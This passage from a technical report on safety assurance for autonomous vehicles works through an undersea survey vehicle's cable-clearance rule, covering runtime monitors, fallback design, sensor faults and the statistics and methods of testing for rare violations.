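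Recording links during the work avoids much of this guessing. *ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all recovery methods, however accurate, operate after the fact. *ProMoTA* (2026) adds that methods based on language models typically examine isolated pairs of records and do not represent the whole chain. The engineer who writes T-14 knows which constraint it is meant to test and can record the link in seconds. A language model can then be used to check existing links and look for gaps. It is least useful for linking a test result to an accepted risk, because a close match between the two documents is no evidence that the official had seen the test result before signing the risk acceptance.

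## Enforcing constraints while the system runs

A learned route planner contains no line of code that implements R-1, the survey vehicle's minimum estimated distance from the cable. Engineers can instead implement R-1 in a separate monitor, which checks what the planner is about to do and overrides it before it breaks the constraint. This approach is called runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such a monitor does not depend on the inner workings of what it checks, which may be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.

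The Department of Defense guidebook presents runtime assurance mainly as protection during tests. It describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy software, with authority to intervene and bring the vehicle to a fail-safe condition. Its responses range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown. The survey vehicle's operators may not receive an alert, so its monitor must be able to steer the vehicle.

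### How a monitor keeps the vehicle away from the cable

The simplest arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. It has four parts:

| Part | On the survey vehicle | What engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted planner | The learned route planner | That it can complete surveys. The cable's safety should not depend on it. |
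| Monitor | Code that predicts the distance from the cable and compares it with R-1 | The prediction is right, and its inputs stay within their error bounds. |
| Switching rule | Use the planner's command if the check passes, and the fallback if it fails. | The switch works every time, and no command can bypass it. |
| Trusted fallback | Turn away from the cable and hold that course. | The vehicle can complete the turn whenever the monitor calls for it. |

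Suppose the monitor runs every 10 seconds. In each cycle:

1. The planner proposes a heading for the next 10 seconds.
2. The monitor predicts where that heading would take the vehicle.
3. From the predicted position, it works out how close the vehicle would come to the cable if it then began the fallback turn.
4. If that distance satisfies R-1, the vehicle follows the planner's heading. Otherwise it starts the fallback at once.

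The third step is necessary because a vehicle can satisfy a constraint now and still be certain to break it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time. In their terms, the constraint set is all the states that satisfy the constraint, and the safe set is the smaller group from which the controller can keep satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in the safe set.

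For the cable, the difference between the two sets is a matter of distance. The 10 minutes allowed for leaving the zone assumed a speed of 1 m/s, but the monitor has to allow for the vehicle's top speed, here 2 m/s. A vehicle heading straight for the cable covers 20 m between checks, and the turn takes it another 60 m closer before it runs parallel. Together these add 80 m to the minimum in R-1. At 40 km after a fix, with a 200 m error bound, the monitor must therefore act at an estimated 780 m:

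| Distance since last fix | Minimum under R-1 | Monitor acts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 500 m | 580 m |
| 10 km | 550 m | 630 m |
| 40 km | 700 m | 780 m |
| 80 km | 900 m | 980 m |

These figures assume still water. A current of 0.5 m/s toward the cable would carry the vehicle roughly 30 m further during the wait and the turn, so at 40 km the monitor would have to act at about 810 m. Hobbs and colleagues handle such disturbances by bounding them and checking every position the vehicle could reach within that bound, instead of a single predicted path.

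The monitor also affects how close the planner can bring the vehicle to the cable. If the planner used the 700 m limit that R-1 permits, the monitor would trigger the fallback every time the vehicle headed straight for the cable. The program should set the planner's limit slightly outside the monitor's, perhaps at 800 m, and accept a narrower survey area.

A simpler monitor that acted at 780 m on any heading, without predicting, would have stopped test T-14, in which the vehicle ran parallel to the cable at an estimated 762 m. The predicting monitor would let that run continue, because a turn away from a parallel course brings the vehicle no closer to the cable. Hobbs and colleagues call the fixed boundary an explicit approach and the running prediction an implicit one. Engineers do most of the calculation for an explicit boundary beforehand, so it needs little computing power on board, but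 they may be unable to work one out for a complicated vehicle. Prediction handles changing surroundings better, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre it forecasts.

### Where the fallback ends

A fallback has to leave the vehicle somewhere it can remain. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Stopping is a poor choice under water, since a current of 0.5 m/s would carry a drifting vehicle 80 m in under three minutes. Heading directly away from the cable works for longer, but eventually the battery runs low or the vehicle approaches another charted cable. A complete fallback for the survey vehicle might be to head away for 1 km, get a position fix and wait for a new route.

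The switching rule also needs a condition for returning control to the planner. An unlatched monitor returns it as soon as the danger has passed. If the plan still includes a survey leg on the far side of the cable, the vehicle will turn back, trigger the fallback again and repeat this until the battery is low. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate condition, such as having a new position fix and a route that keeps clear of the cable.

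Engineers disagree about how much they must verify the fallback. Some rely on a simple manoeuvre that they have verified thoroughly in advance. Others let unverified software, even a neural network, propose escape routes, provided that the monitor checks each one. If the software fails to find a new safe route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. This second design can handle more situations but depends more on the monitor's predictions, so the fixed turn is easier to defend for one charted cable.

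### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either accepts the planner's command or discards it. Active set invariance filtering, the other main approach that Hobbs and colleagues describe, finds the permitted command closest to the one the planner wanted. Let *h* be the vehicle's clearance above the minimum:

*h* = *E* − 500 − 0.005*d*

The filter chooses the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>planner</sub>‖² while satisfying

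d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

The inequality, called a barrier constraint, limits how fast the clearance may shrink. The limit tightens as *h* approaches zero, and α sets how early this begins.

With α at 0.01 per second, a vehicle with 100 m of clearance may close on the cable at up to about 1 m/s. If the planner heads straight for the cable at 2 m/s and the filter can change only the heading, it turns the vehicle 60° aside, which halves the closing speed. At 50 m of clearance the angle is about 76°, and at zero the vehicle runs parallel to the cable. A real filter would also have to model how long the vehicle takes to turn, and engineers would have to prove that the vehicle always has a command within its limits that satisfies the inequality.

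This suits a survey, since the vehicle can keep mapping along the edge of the permitted area. It also avoids the rapid switching that can wear out a Simplex vehicle's actuators. But a filtered vehicle may spend hours near the boundary, where a navigation error matters most, and follow a track that nobody planned. The filter also usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for one family of these filters, in which a backup manoeuvre defines the safe set. A vehicle with a small processor could then evaluate a formula instead of solving the optimisation problem.

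For a hard limit such as the cable, Simplex is the better starting point because a tester can examine one turn and one switch separately. It is also further along in certification. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first ASTM International standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft used the Simplex architecture, and the second edition allowed other filters.

### A monitor in service on the F-16

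The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16 fighters in the autumn of 2014. It is a Simplex monitor in which a human pilot takes the place of the planner. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with stored terrain data plus a buffer. If the path meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

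In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its developers ranked their requirements in a surprising order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance. One pilot in a study thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

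The developers therefore needed a way to measure whether a recovery was unnecessary. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and triggered a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. A recovery that started after that limit did not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

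The 2016 recovery is strong evidence that a monitor can work outside a laboratory, since the pilot could not act and the radio calls had failed. It does not establish a success rate, and neither would a long list of saves, because an analyst would also need to know about the collisions the system failed to prevent.

The survey vehicle also cannot use the Auto GCAS design unchanged. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which is sensible when a pilot is flying. On the survey vehicle, a monitor that did not intervene after a navigation fault would leave the untrusted planner in sole control, so the monitor must default to the fallback. The "do not interfere" rule also should not take priority over protecting the cable, since an interruption delays the survey, while a damaged cable may cost millions.

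### The sidecar proposal

Fasano and Silva propose a similar separation for undersea vehicles. The mission software runs in one container, a package that includes its own supporting files and runs separately from others on the same computer. The prohibitions run in a second container, which they call a sidecar. The sidecar monitors the mission software's decisions and blocks any that would break a constraint, even when no operator is in contact.

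Ideally, an independent authority would develop or certify the sidecar, or a different contractor would build it, perhaps under its own contract line. A contractor whose payment depends on survey coverage has a reason to reduce the margin around the cable, which a contractor responsible only for the limits would not have. The second contractor may, however, have an incentive to make the sidecar stop surveys unnecessarily, because stopping them prevents damage to the cable. The program office would therefore also need to set a limit on unnecessary interventions.

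Fasano and Silva add that independence does not require a separate physical system. That is true of organisational independence, but containers on one computer normally share its processor, power supply and the core of its operating system. A fault in any of these could stop the planner and the sidecar together. If the vehicle then continued on its last heading, nothing would turn it away from the cable. A separate small processor with control of the rudder would remove much of this weakness, though it would take up some space and use some power.

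Blocking bad decisions is also not enough. The hazard analysis found that the vehicle could reach the cable because the planner failed to command a turn, which leaves no command to block. Fasano and Silva discuss abort conditions and safe states under requirements and testing, but they describe the sidecar's primary function only as monitoring and prevention. The Simplex fallback handles the case of the missing command.

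### Its roots in run-time ethics checks

The thesis cites earlier work at the same school for the sidecar's job of preventing forbidden actions. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) presented a controller for unmanned vehicles, with an undersea vehicle as the example. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) described a version modelled on a submarine's crew. The lowest software layer works the rudder and propeller, as enlisted crew would. The middle layer navigates and tracks the surroundings, like the officers on watch. The top layer chooses the next goal, like the commanding officer.

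The top layer follows mission orders written as a small set of goals, each of which ends in success or failure. In the main example, the vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets another vehicle and goes to a recovery position. If the search of area A fails, it skips the sample, and if the sampling fails, it goes straight to recovery. These orders allow only 18 sequences of success and failure, so a person can work through all of them before launch.

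Brutzman and colleagues add constraints to these orders instead of building a separate monitor. Each constraint must hold for a goal to start and continue, and a violation counts as failure of the goal. In one walk-through, a human tester answered "no" to the program's prompt about whether it could search area A ethically. The program moved on to area B, received another "no" and aborted the mission. The vehicle can also refer a doubtful decision to a human commander if it has a working communications link.

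The design requires every constraint to be a question with a determinable yes-or-no answer. "Is the vehicle outside the hazardous area?" qualifies if the sensors can answer it. But the middle layer, which also navigates, supplies that answer, so the exhaustive walk-through can check what the vehicle does after a "no" but not whether the sensors and software will produce a "no" at the right time. The sidecar separates answering these questions from navigating, so it changes the 2013 design more than the citation suggests.

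Later work refined the mission orders. The Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, shows missions in which each goal can end in success, failure or an exception. The third result can distinguish a vehicle that could not finish a survey leg from one that a constraint kept out of a closed area, and commanders may want different next steps for the two. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues translate the orders into a formal description in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, so that software can check whether the orders comply with the constraints. The evidence for this work comes mostly from simulations and human walk-throughs, and a 2020 project briefing still listed certification through field experiments as a next step.

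### How far a monitor simplifies assurance

Fasano and Silva write that the sidecar "simplifies assurance" because certification can focus on fixed constraints rather than the learned model's internal logic. Hobbs and colleagues similarly argue that, with runtime assurance in general, a more complex planner does not make the safety case harder, and engineers do not have to verify the monitor again for a new planner.

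The cable example shows why this is plausible, because the engineers can reduce the argument to four assumptions: the navigation error stays within 200 m, the vehicle travels at most 20 m between checks, the turn takes at most 60 m, and the chart is right. If all four hold, a vehicle that starts its turn at an estimated 780 m from the cable stays at least 500 m away, since 780 − 200 − 20 − 60 = 500. The engineers can reach that conclusion without examining the planner's parameters. Under MIL-STD-882E, an independent monitor also moves the planner out of the most demanding software category.

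The remaining work is to support the assumptions and verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The guidebook lists this extra verification among the drawbacks of runtime assurance, along with added complexity and computing load. It also describes defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time as a significant challenge. A boundary based on distance from a line on a chart is one of the simplest kinds.

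A system with a monitor still needs a good planner, because the fallback can fail each time the planner triggers it. If the fallback fails once in every 10,000 uses and the planner triggers it once in 100 missions, the vehicle will enter the zone on about one mission in a million. If the planner triggers it 10 times per mission, the vehicle will enter the zone on about one mission in 1,000. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance should add to, and cannot replace, confidence in the main controller.

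Developers can also use the monitor while training a learned planner. This lets the planner practise without wrecking the vehicle, but the planner may then learn to rely on the monitor to block unsafe commands. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the right way to combine the monitor with training is an open research question. Developers could at least penalise each intervention during training and count how often the finished planner triggers one.

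Recent DoD-related documents recommend monitors for learned systems but offer little evidence on how well they perform. The 2025 guidebook lists black-box components and systems that keep learning among the problems runtime assurance helps with, but its section on the method reports no trial. Fasano and Silva's 2026 application to an undersea program is notional, and they say it is not empirical validation. The guidebook also allows the monitor to use machine learning to detect anomalies. A program could safely use a learned detector if it can only start the fallback early and can never cancel it. The detector's mistakes would then waste survey time without weakening the R-1 check.

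### When the sensors are wrong

If the planner and the monitor use the same position estimate, one fault can cause errors in both. If the navigation error were 300 m instead of the assumed 200 m, the monitor would not intervene at an estimated 790 m from the cable, although the vehicle might already be inside the zone.

Simple checks catch some of these faults. Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing whether each component is still sending signals and whether incoming data are reasonable. If a vehicle can travel at most 20 m between checks, a reported jump of 300 m must be an error. This check would miss slow drift, because each change would be small enough to pass.

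Independent sensing is a better answer. An acoustic beacon near the cable, for example, could give the monitor a range that does not depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own motion, although somebody would have to install and maintain it. Duplicating the navigation unit helps less than it seems to. If each unit exceeds its error bound on one mission in 1,000 and the two fail independently, both will be wrong on one mission in a million. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both units, such as a faulty software update, both will be wrong on about one in 10,000.

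A wider margin also helps, as long as the error has some limit, but it reduces the survey area on every mission, including those where the navigation works.

### When the vehicle cannot observe what is forbidden

A safety margin around charted cables, however wide, does not protect a cable that is missing from the chart. A vehicle sent to map poorly known waters will often be where the charts are worst, although Brutzman and colleagues considered the undersea setting relatively easy because charts usually show seabed infrastructure. If the monitor relies on a learned sonar classifier that finds 95% of cables, it will miss one in 20, however well engineers have verified the rest of the monitor.

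Other prohibitions concern things no sensor can measure, such as causing a diplomatic crisis. As with proportionality, the monitor can enforce only an observable substitute, such as a list of closed areas with boundaries drawn cautiously.

### When there is no safe way out

Suppose two protected cables run parallel, 1,500 m apart, and the vehicle is surveying between them with the cruder fixed-boundary monitor. Just after a fix, the monitor acts at 580 m from each cable, which leaves a corridor 340 m wide. The corridor narrows as the position error grows and closes 34 km after the fix. From then on, every position between the cables is too close to at least one of them, and the vehicle can't turn away from one cable without heading toward the other.

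By that point the monitor has no good option, so it has to prevent the situation. Hobbs and colleagues call the relevant property viability, meaning that an action that is safe now must not remove every safe action later. For the corridor, the monitor should block entry unless the vehicle can get out well before 34 km or obtain another fix inside. This is more demanding than a distance check because the monitor has to check the whole leg and the way out.

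### When constraints conflict

Separate monitors can each be correct and still require opposite actions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. One modular design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may avoid the ground and then leave the permitted area. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits. It would usually find better solutions, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

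The survey vehicle could face the same problem if a crewed submarine approached from the side away from the cable. Turning away from the cable would risk a collision, and holding course would break SC-1. A program with 50 constraints has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, not counting combinations of three or more. Most pairs will never interact, but somebody has to establish which ones can, and this work removes much of the simplicity of a single monitor.

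When no manoeuvre satisfies every constraint, the software can use a ranking of the constraints to choose one. The people who set the ranking need authority over both risks, since an engineer cannot decide alone that a submarine's crew matters more than a cable, even if nearly everyone would agree. Ranking the crew first creates an exception to SC-1. That exception belongs in the requirements baseline, where the official who accepts the risk can see it.

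## Testing that a prohibited behaviour does not occur

To check whether the survey vehicle's sonar detects 90% of objects on the seabed, a test team can lay out 100 objects and count the detections. Each object adds information, whether the sonar detects it or misses it. Testing that the vehicle stays at least 500 m from the cable is harder because the team hopes to see no violations. A vehicle that broke this limit on one mission in 200 would still have a 61% chance of completing 100 missions without a violation, so 100 clean missions would not be enough to distinguish it from a vehicle that never breaks the limit.

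Running more missions helps only slowly, so test teams also search for violations, deliberately cause faults and, where they can, prove that parts of the software cannot break the rule.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose each mission has the same probability *p* of a violation and the missions are independent. The probability that *n* missions in a row are clean is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long clean record is very unlikely, so the team can rule out any *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest *p* it cannot rule out satisfies

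(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is the 95% upper limit on the violation rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the limit is about 3/*n*. With 60-hour missions, the time needed at sea soon becomes absurd:

| Clean missions | 95% upper limit | Continuous running time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 2 years |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 205 years |
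| 3,000,000 | About one in a million | 20,500 years |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but 300 missions without a violation are weak evidence of that. A vehicle that violates the constraint in 0.1% of missions would still complete 300 without a violation 74% of the time. A single violation raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 missions. The team would then need about 470 missions in total, with no second violation, to bring the limit back to 1%.

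Carmakers have the same problem. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) states that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing to show with statistical confidence that automated cars match the fatality rate of human drivers.

A program can save time by testing a shorter event instead of a whole mission. If the vehicle's safety depends on its fallback turn away from the cable, the team can test only the turn. At 10 minutes each, 30,000 turns would take about seven months, instead of 205 years for whole missions. If none failed, the test would support a failure rate of at most 0.01% per turn, but the limit per mission would be higher if the vehicle made several turns.

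### When the calculation is valid

The formula assumes that trials are independent, and test runs often aren't. If the team does 10 short runs a day for 30 days, all the runs on one day share the same current and sensor calibration. In the worst case, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Repeating a simulation with identical inputs and deterministic software adds no evidence.

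The test conditions also have to match those of real missions. Suppose strong currents occur on 5% of missions and the vehicle breaks the rule on half of those. Its overall violation rate is 2.5%, but 300 test runs in calm water could produce no violations and appear to support a limit of 1%.

Finally, the team has to detect violations. If its tracking recognises only half of them, the limit doubles. The vehicle's own log is a poor detector, because a navigation error that takes the vehicle into the zone also makes the log show it outside. *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016), a patent held by Johns Hopkins University, describes a monitoring device for autonomous vehicles that has its own, independent navigation equipment. An independent track still has some error, so if it is accurate to 20 m, the team should treat any recorded distance below 520 m as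 a possible violation.

Detectors can also raise false alarms. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, used a decision tree to judge simulated drone flights automatically. Three of the 11 kinds of failure it reported were mistakes in the tree, which did not account for the autopilot treating two of its modes as the same.

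### Methods that get more from each run

The number of runs matters less if the team chooses them well. These methods differ mainly in what they need and what their results mean:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed experiment | Conditions to vary, with a few values for each | The effect of each condition, and some combinations that cause trouble | What happens at untested combinations |
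| Boundary search | A simulator, ranges of conditions and a way to score runs | Similar scenarios with different outcomes | How often real missions will meet them |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, the likelihood of each disturbance and a definition of failure | The most likely failure that the search found | The total probability of failure |
| Importance sampling | The same, plus a known bias toward dangerous conditions | An estimated failure rate | The true rate, if the assumed likelihoods are wrong |
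| Fault injection | A working system and a list of faults | The system's response to each fault | Its response to other faults |
| Failure path testing | Sequences of events that could lead to failure | Whether the system recovers, stops safely or fails | What happens on paths nobody listed |
| Formal verification | A model, a property and assumptions | A proof or a counterexample | Whether the model and assumptions match the vehicle |

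Designed experiments are the simplest method. The team might test four values each of the current, the heading, the distance since the last position fix, the sonar's condition and the battery charge. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs, but a standard design covers every pair of values for any two factors in 16. Those 16 runs may miss a violation that occurs only when a strong current, a long gap since the last fix and a low battery coincide.

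Software can also generate conditions at random. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends varying the surroundings, such as weather and terrain, and the vehicle's properties, such as sensor noise and actuator limits. It warns that people who know the domain must set realistic ranges and that a biased choice of conditions can skew the results. For example, if the software picks every current from 0 to 2 m/s equally often, but real currents rarely exceed 0.5 m/s, the share of runs that fail will be a poor estimate of the failure rate at sea.

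### Boundary search on an undersea vehicle

Most runs are uninformative because the outcome is never in doubt. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed, looks for conditions in which a small change alters the outcome. The guidebook lists it among the tools for this kind of search. It works in four steps:

1. A test engineer chooses the conditions to vary and the scores that define success.
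2. RAPT runs some simulations and fits a quick approximate model to the results.
3. It picks further scenarios where the model predicts highly variable outcomes and where it has run few simulations, and updates the model as results arrive.
4. It groups the outcomes and pairs neighbouring scenarios that ended differently.

Engineers can then test a few of these pairs at sea instead of using scarce live tests on scenarios whose outcomes they can already predict.

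In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) used the tool on a problem very similar to the cable problem. Their simulated vehicle had to explore two areas, avoid obstacles and no-go areas, and reach a recovery point with enough fuel. Its sonar could detect the obstacles but not the no-go areas, so it had to know its own position to avoid those. To see how navigation drift affected the outcome, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios with different start times and positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, and ran each one 10 times.

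Identical scenarios ended differently from run to run. In one example, the vehicle completed its mission safely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed the mission but broke a safety limit on the third. The planning software did not account for error in its position estimate, so even a small one could take the vehicle through a no-go area. The growing margin in R-1, the survey vehicle's minimum distance rule, is meant to prevent this failure.

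Drift also made the search less useful. On simplified test functions that imitated the simulator, RAPT's adaptive search found boundaries more precisely than evenly spread samples did, but its advantage shrank as the noise grew. At high noise, the search also spread its samples evenly, because no clear boundary was left to find. In the vehicle simulation, a drift of 1 m/s turned the whole test space into a boundary. That is an extreme case, since the survey vehicle's error bound at a speed of 1 m/s is only 5 mm/s.

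Mullins and colleagues got much more stable results when they grouped runs by distances, such as how close the vehicle came to a waypoint, instead of by pass or fail. Under pass/fail scoring, two runs with almost identical tracks could count as opposites because one just touched a no-go area. Grouping by distance revealed real changes in behaviour, such as a different decision about when to return home. For the cable, the test team should likewise record the closest approach on every run, since a vehicle that comes within 501 m of the cable complies but still deserves attention.

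### How search methods compare

In recent comparisons, directed search has found failures faster than random testing, but the best method depends on the system. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compared ways to find conditions in which learned models of the world go wrong, giving each search 64 attempts to find one of 12,016 candidates that reached a set level of error. Random search succeeded in 10.9% of its runs, an established method called GP-UCB in 40.6% and the paper's own method in 54.7%. The gap between the last two could be due to chance at that error threshold, although the paper's method also did better on average across 16 thresholds.

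In *DreamTest* (2026), each search proposed 50 test configurations for a learned controller, and a simulator confirmed how many were new failures:

| Search method | Parking task | Small self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing, which improves on a known case step by step | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| Genetic algorithm, which combines and alters known cases | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Ranking a fresh set of candidates | 6.6 | 12.2 |

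Hill climbing was the best method for parking but among the worst for the car, where the two methods that started from known failures spent much of their budget finding the same failures again. A program with time for only one search would therefore do better to split that time between two methods that work differently than to risk choosing the wrong one.

Low-detail simulations can also screen candidate tests for detailed simulations. *SimFusion* (2026) combined the two to test automated driving software and found failures up to three times as fast as detailed simulation alone, while running up to 31.4% fewer detailed tests. In one comparison, it took an average of 62 seconds per confirmed failure, including setup time, against 99 seconds for a rival method using a fast approximate model.

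None of these figures is a failure rate for the system under test. Hill climbing's 14.5 new failures in 50 attempts do not mean that the controller fails on 29% of parking manoeuvres, because the search deliberately looked where failures were likely. *Where World Models Break* likewise says that its results do not estimate how common failures would be in use.

### From found failures to a failure rate

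*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. Program offices can easily confuse them because each may produce a similar list of failed runs.

Adaptive stress testing addresses the second task. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) describes a learning algorithm that controls the disturbances in a simulation and is rewarded for causing a failure through likely events. For the cable, the algorithm might apply small currents and navigation errors to the vehicle every few seconds. It would soon learn to produce a plausible sequence of small errors rather than one enormous, improbable current, which makes its findings more useful to engineers.

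Koren and Corso note that finding the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This holds only if the algorithm really has found the most likely failure, and the bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total probability of failure is about 0.5%. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches of this kind tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

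Importance sampling can produce a rate. The team deliberately tests dangerous conditions more often than the vehicle will meet them, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. If *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean run, the estimate is

*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *v*<sub>*i*</sub> × *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *f* is the probability of the conditions *x*<sub>*i*</sub> on real missions, and *q* is their probability in the test.

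Suppose strong currents occur on 1% of real missions, but the team simulates them in 500 of its 1,000 runs. It sees 50 violations, all in strong currents, so the raw rate is 5%. Each strong-current run has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. If strong currents actually occur on 3% of missions, the rate is 0.3%, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

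The other 500 runs had no violations, but by the earlier formula they are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary conditions, six times the estimate. Because the team concentrated on strong currents, it learned less about the conditions on 99% of missions. It should report that uncertainty with the estimate.

Reweighting needs a known *q*, so the team has to plan for it before testing. A search like RAPT chooses each scenario based on earlier results, usually without assigning it a probability. Without those probabilities, the team cannot correct for the search's bias afterwards. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for aiming to estimate the failure probability from the start, because the same work also finds individual failures and shows which are most likely.

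### Causing faults on purpose

Many violations occur only after something fails, so testers use fault injection to cause failures deliberately, for example by falsifying a sensor reading or stopping a software process. The guidebook recommends a test interface that lets them alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control software. Failure path testing extends this to sequences of events, such as a lost connection followed by a restart with an out-of-date position. The guidebook advises acquisition programs to automate these tests where they can, and to check that the system recovers or stops safely. It cautions that listing every path is difficult in a complex system.

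Timing alone can determine whether a fault causes a violation. Chambers and colleagues tested whether a human pilot could take control of a drone during take-off. With a delay of up to a second, the attempt failed in all 20 runs. With a delay of one to five seconds, it failed in 65% of runs. With a longer delay it always succeeded, so a test that used only a long delay would have missed the problem. The drone's autopilot was still in a different mode for the first few seconds, and its developers had not known that this would matter.

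Chambers and colleagues saw 77 failing runs in 11,160 simulated flights. After they removed the false alarms, eight real faults remained. The drone's developers had found only one of these during 18 months of normal development, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that systematic fault testing finds problems that ordinary testing misses, though it comes from a single system built by the same research group.

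### Formal verification as evidence

A proof avoids the 3/*n* problem because it covers every case in a model rather than a sample. Engineers could model the survey vehicle's monitor and use a tool to prove that the true distance never falls below 500 m. The model would allow any heading the planner might output, any distance since the last fix up to 80 km, and any navigation error within the 0.5% bound.

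A proof is valid only under the model's assumptions. The tool may well find a proof if the engineers assume still water, but it will return a counterexample if they add a current of 0.5 m/s toward the cable. In that counterexample, the vehicle starts its turn at an estimated 780 m and drifts to within 470 m of the cable. Testing is therefore still necessary to check the assumptions, above all the error bound and the distance the vehicle needs to turn.

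Proofs are also hard to extend to a whole vehicle. Chambers and colleagues describe formal verification as limited to well-defined components and impractical for complete drone systems that keep changing. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), runtime monitors are the most likely near-term route to certification until engineers can prove the properties of neural network controllers. To prove that a learned sonar classifier finds every cable, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of what a cable looks like on sonar.

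### A test set for the cable rule

A test set for the cable needs to cover normal missions, difficult conditions and faults. Unless the table states otherwise, each test starts 40 km after a fix, when R-1 requires an estimated distance of at least 700 m.

| Test | What the team does | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Direct approach | Replaces the planner with a script that steers straight for the cable at 2 m/s | The estimate stays at or above 700 m and the true distance at or above 500 m. |
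| Drift within the bound | Adds a navigation error of 0.5% of distance travelled, toward the cable | The true distance stays at or above 500 m. |
| Drift beyond the bound | Raises the error to 0.8% | The vehicle detects the excess, or leaves the zone within 10 minutes of its next fix. |
| False position fix | Sends a fix that is 300 m too far from the cable | The software rejects the fix. |
| Stopped monitor | Stops the monitor just after it approves a heading at 780 m | The fallback turn starts at the first missed check. |
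| Stuck monitor | Makes the monitor approve every heading | A separate check detects the fault. |
| Strong current | Adds a current of 0.5 m/s toward the cable | The true distance stays at or above 500 m. |
| Missing cable | Removes the cable from the chart | None. The team records how close the vehicle comes. |
| Normal survey | Runs a full mission without faults | The vehicle finishes within 72 hours and makes no unnecessary turns. |

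In the test of drift beyond the bound, an error of 0.8% of the distance travelled amounts to 320 m after 40 km, so the vehicle could be 380 m from the cable when its estimated distance is 700 m. The test shows how large the violation would be and whether anything on board would detect it, but it cannot make such drift safe.

A false fix is more dangerous than drift because it also removes the safety margin. After a fix, the software sets its estimate of the position error to zero, so the monitor does not act until the vehicle's estimated distance from the cable is 580 m. If the fix is wrong by 300 m, the vehicle could finish its turn 200 m from the cable. The software can reject a fix with an error that large, because a genuine fix after 40 km should move the position estimate by no more than 200 m. However, it would accept a fix that is wrong by 150 m, and the vehicle could then come within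 350 m of the cable. To prevent this, the vehicle could keep its old margin until a second, independent fix agrees with the first.

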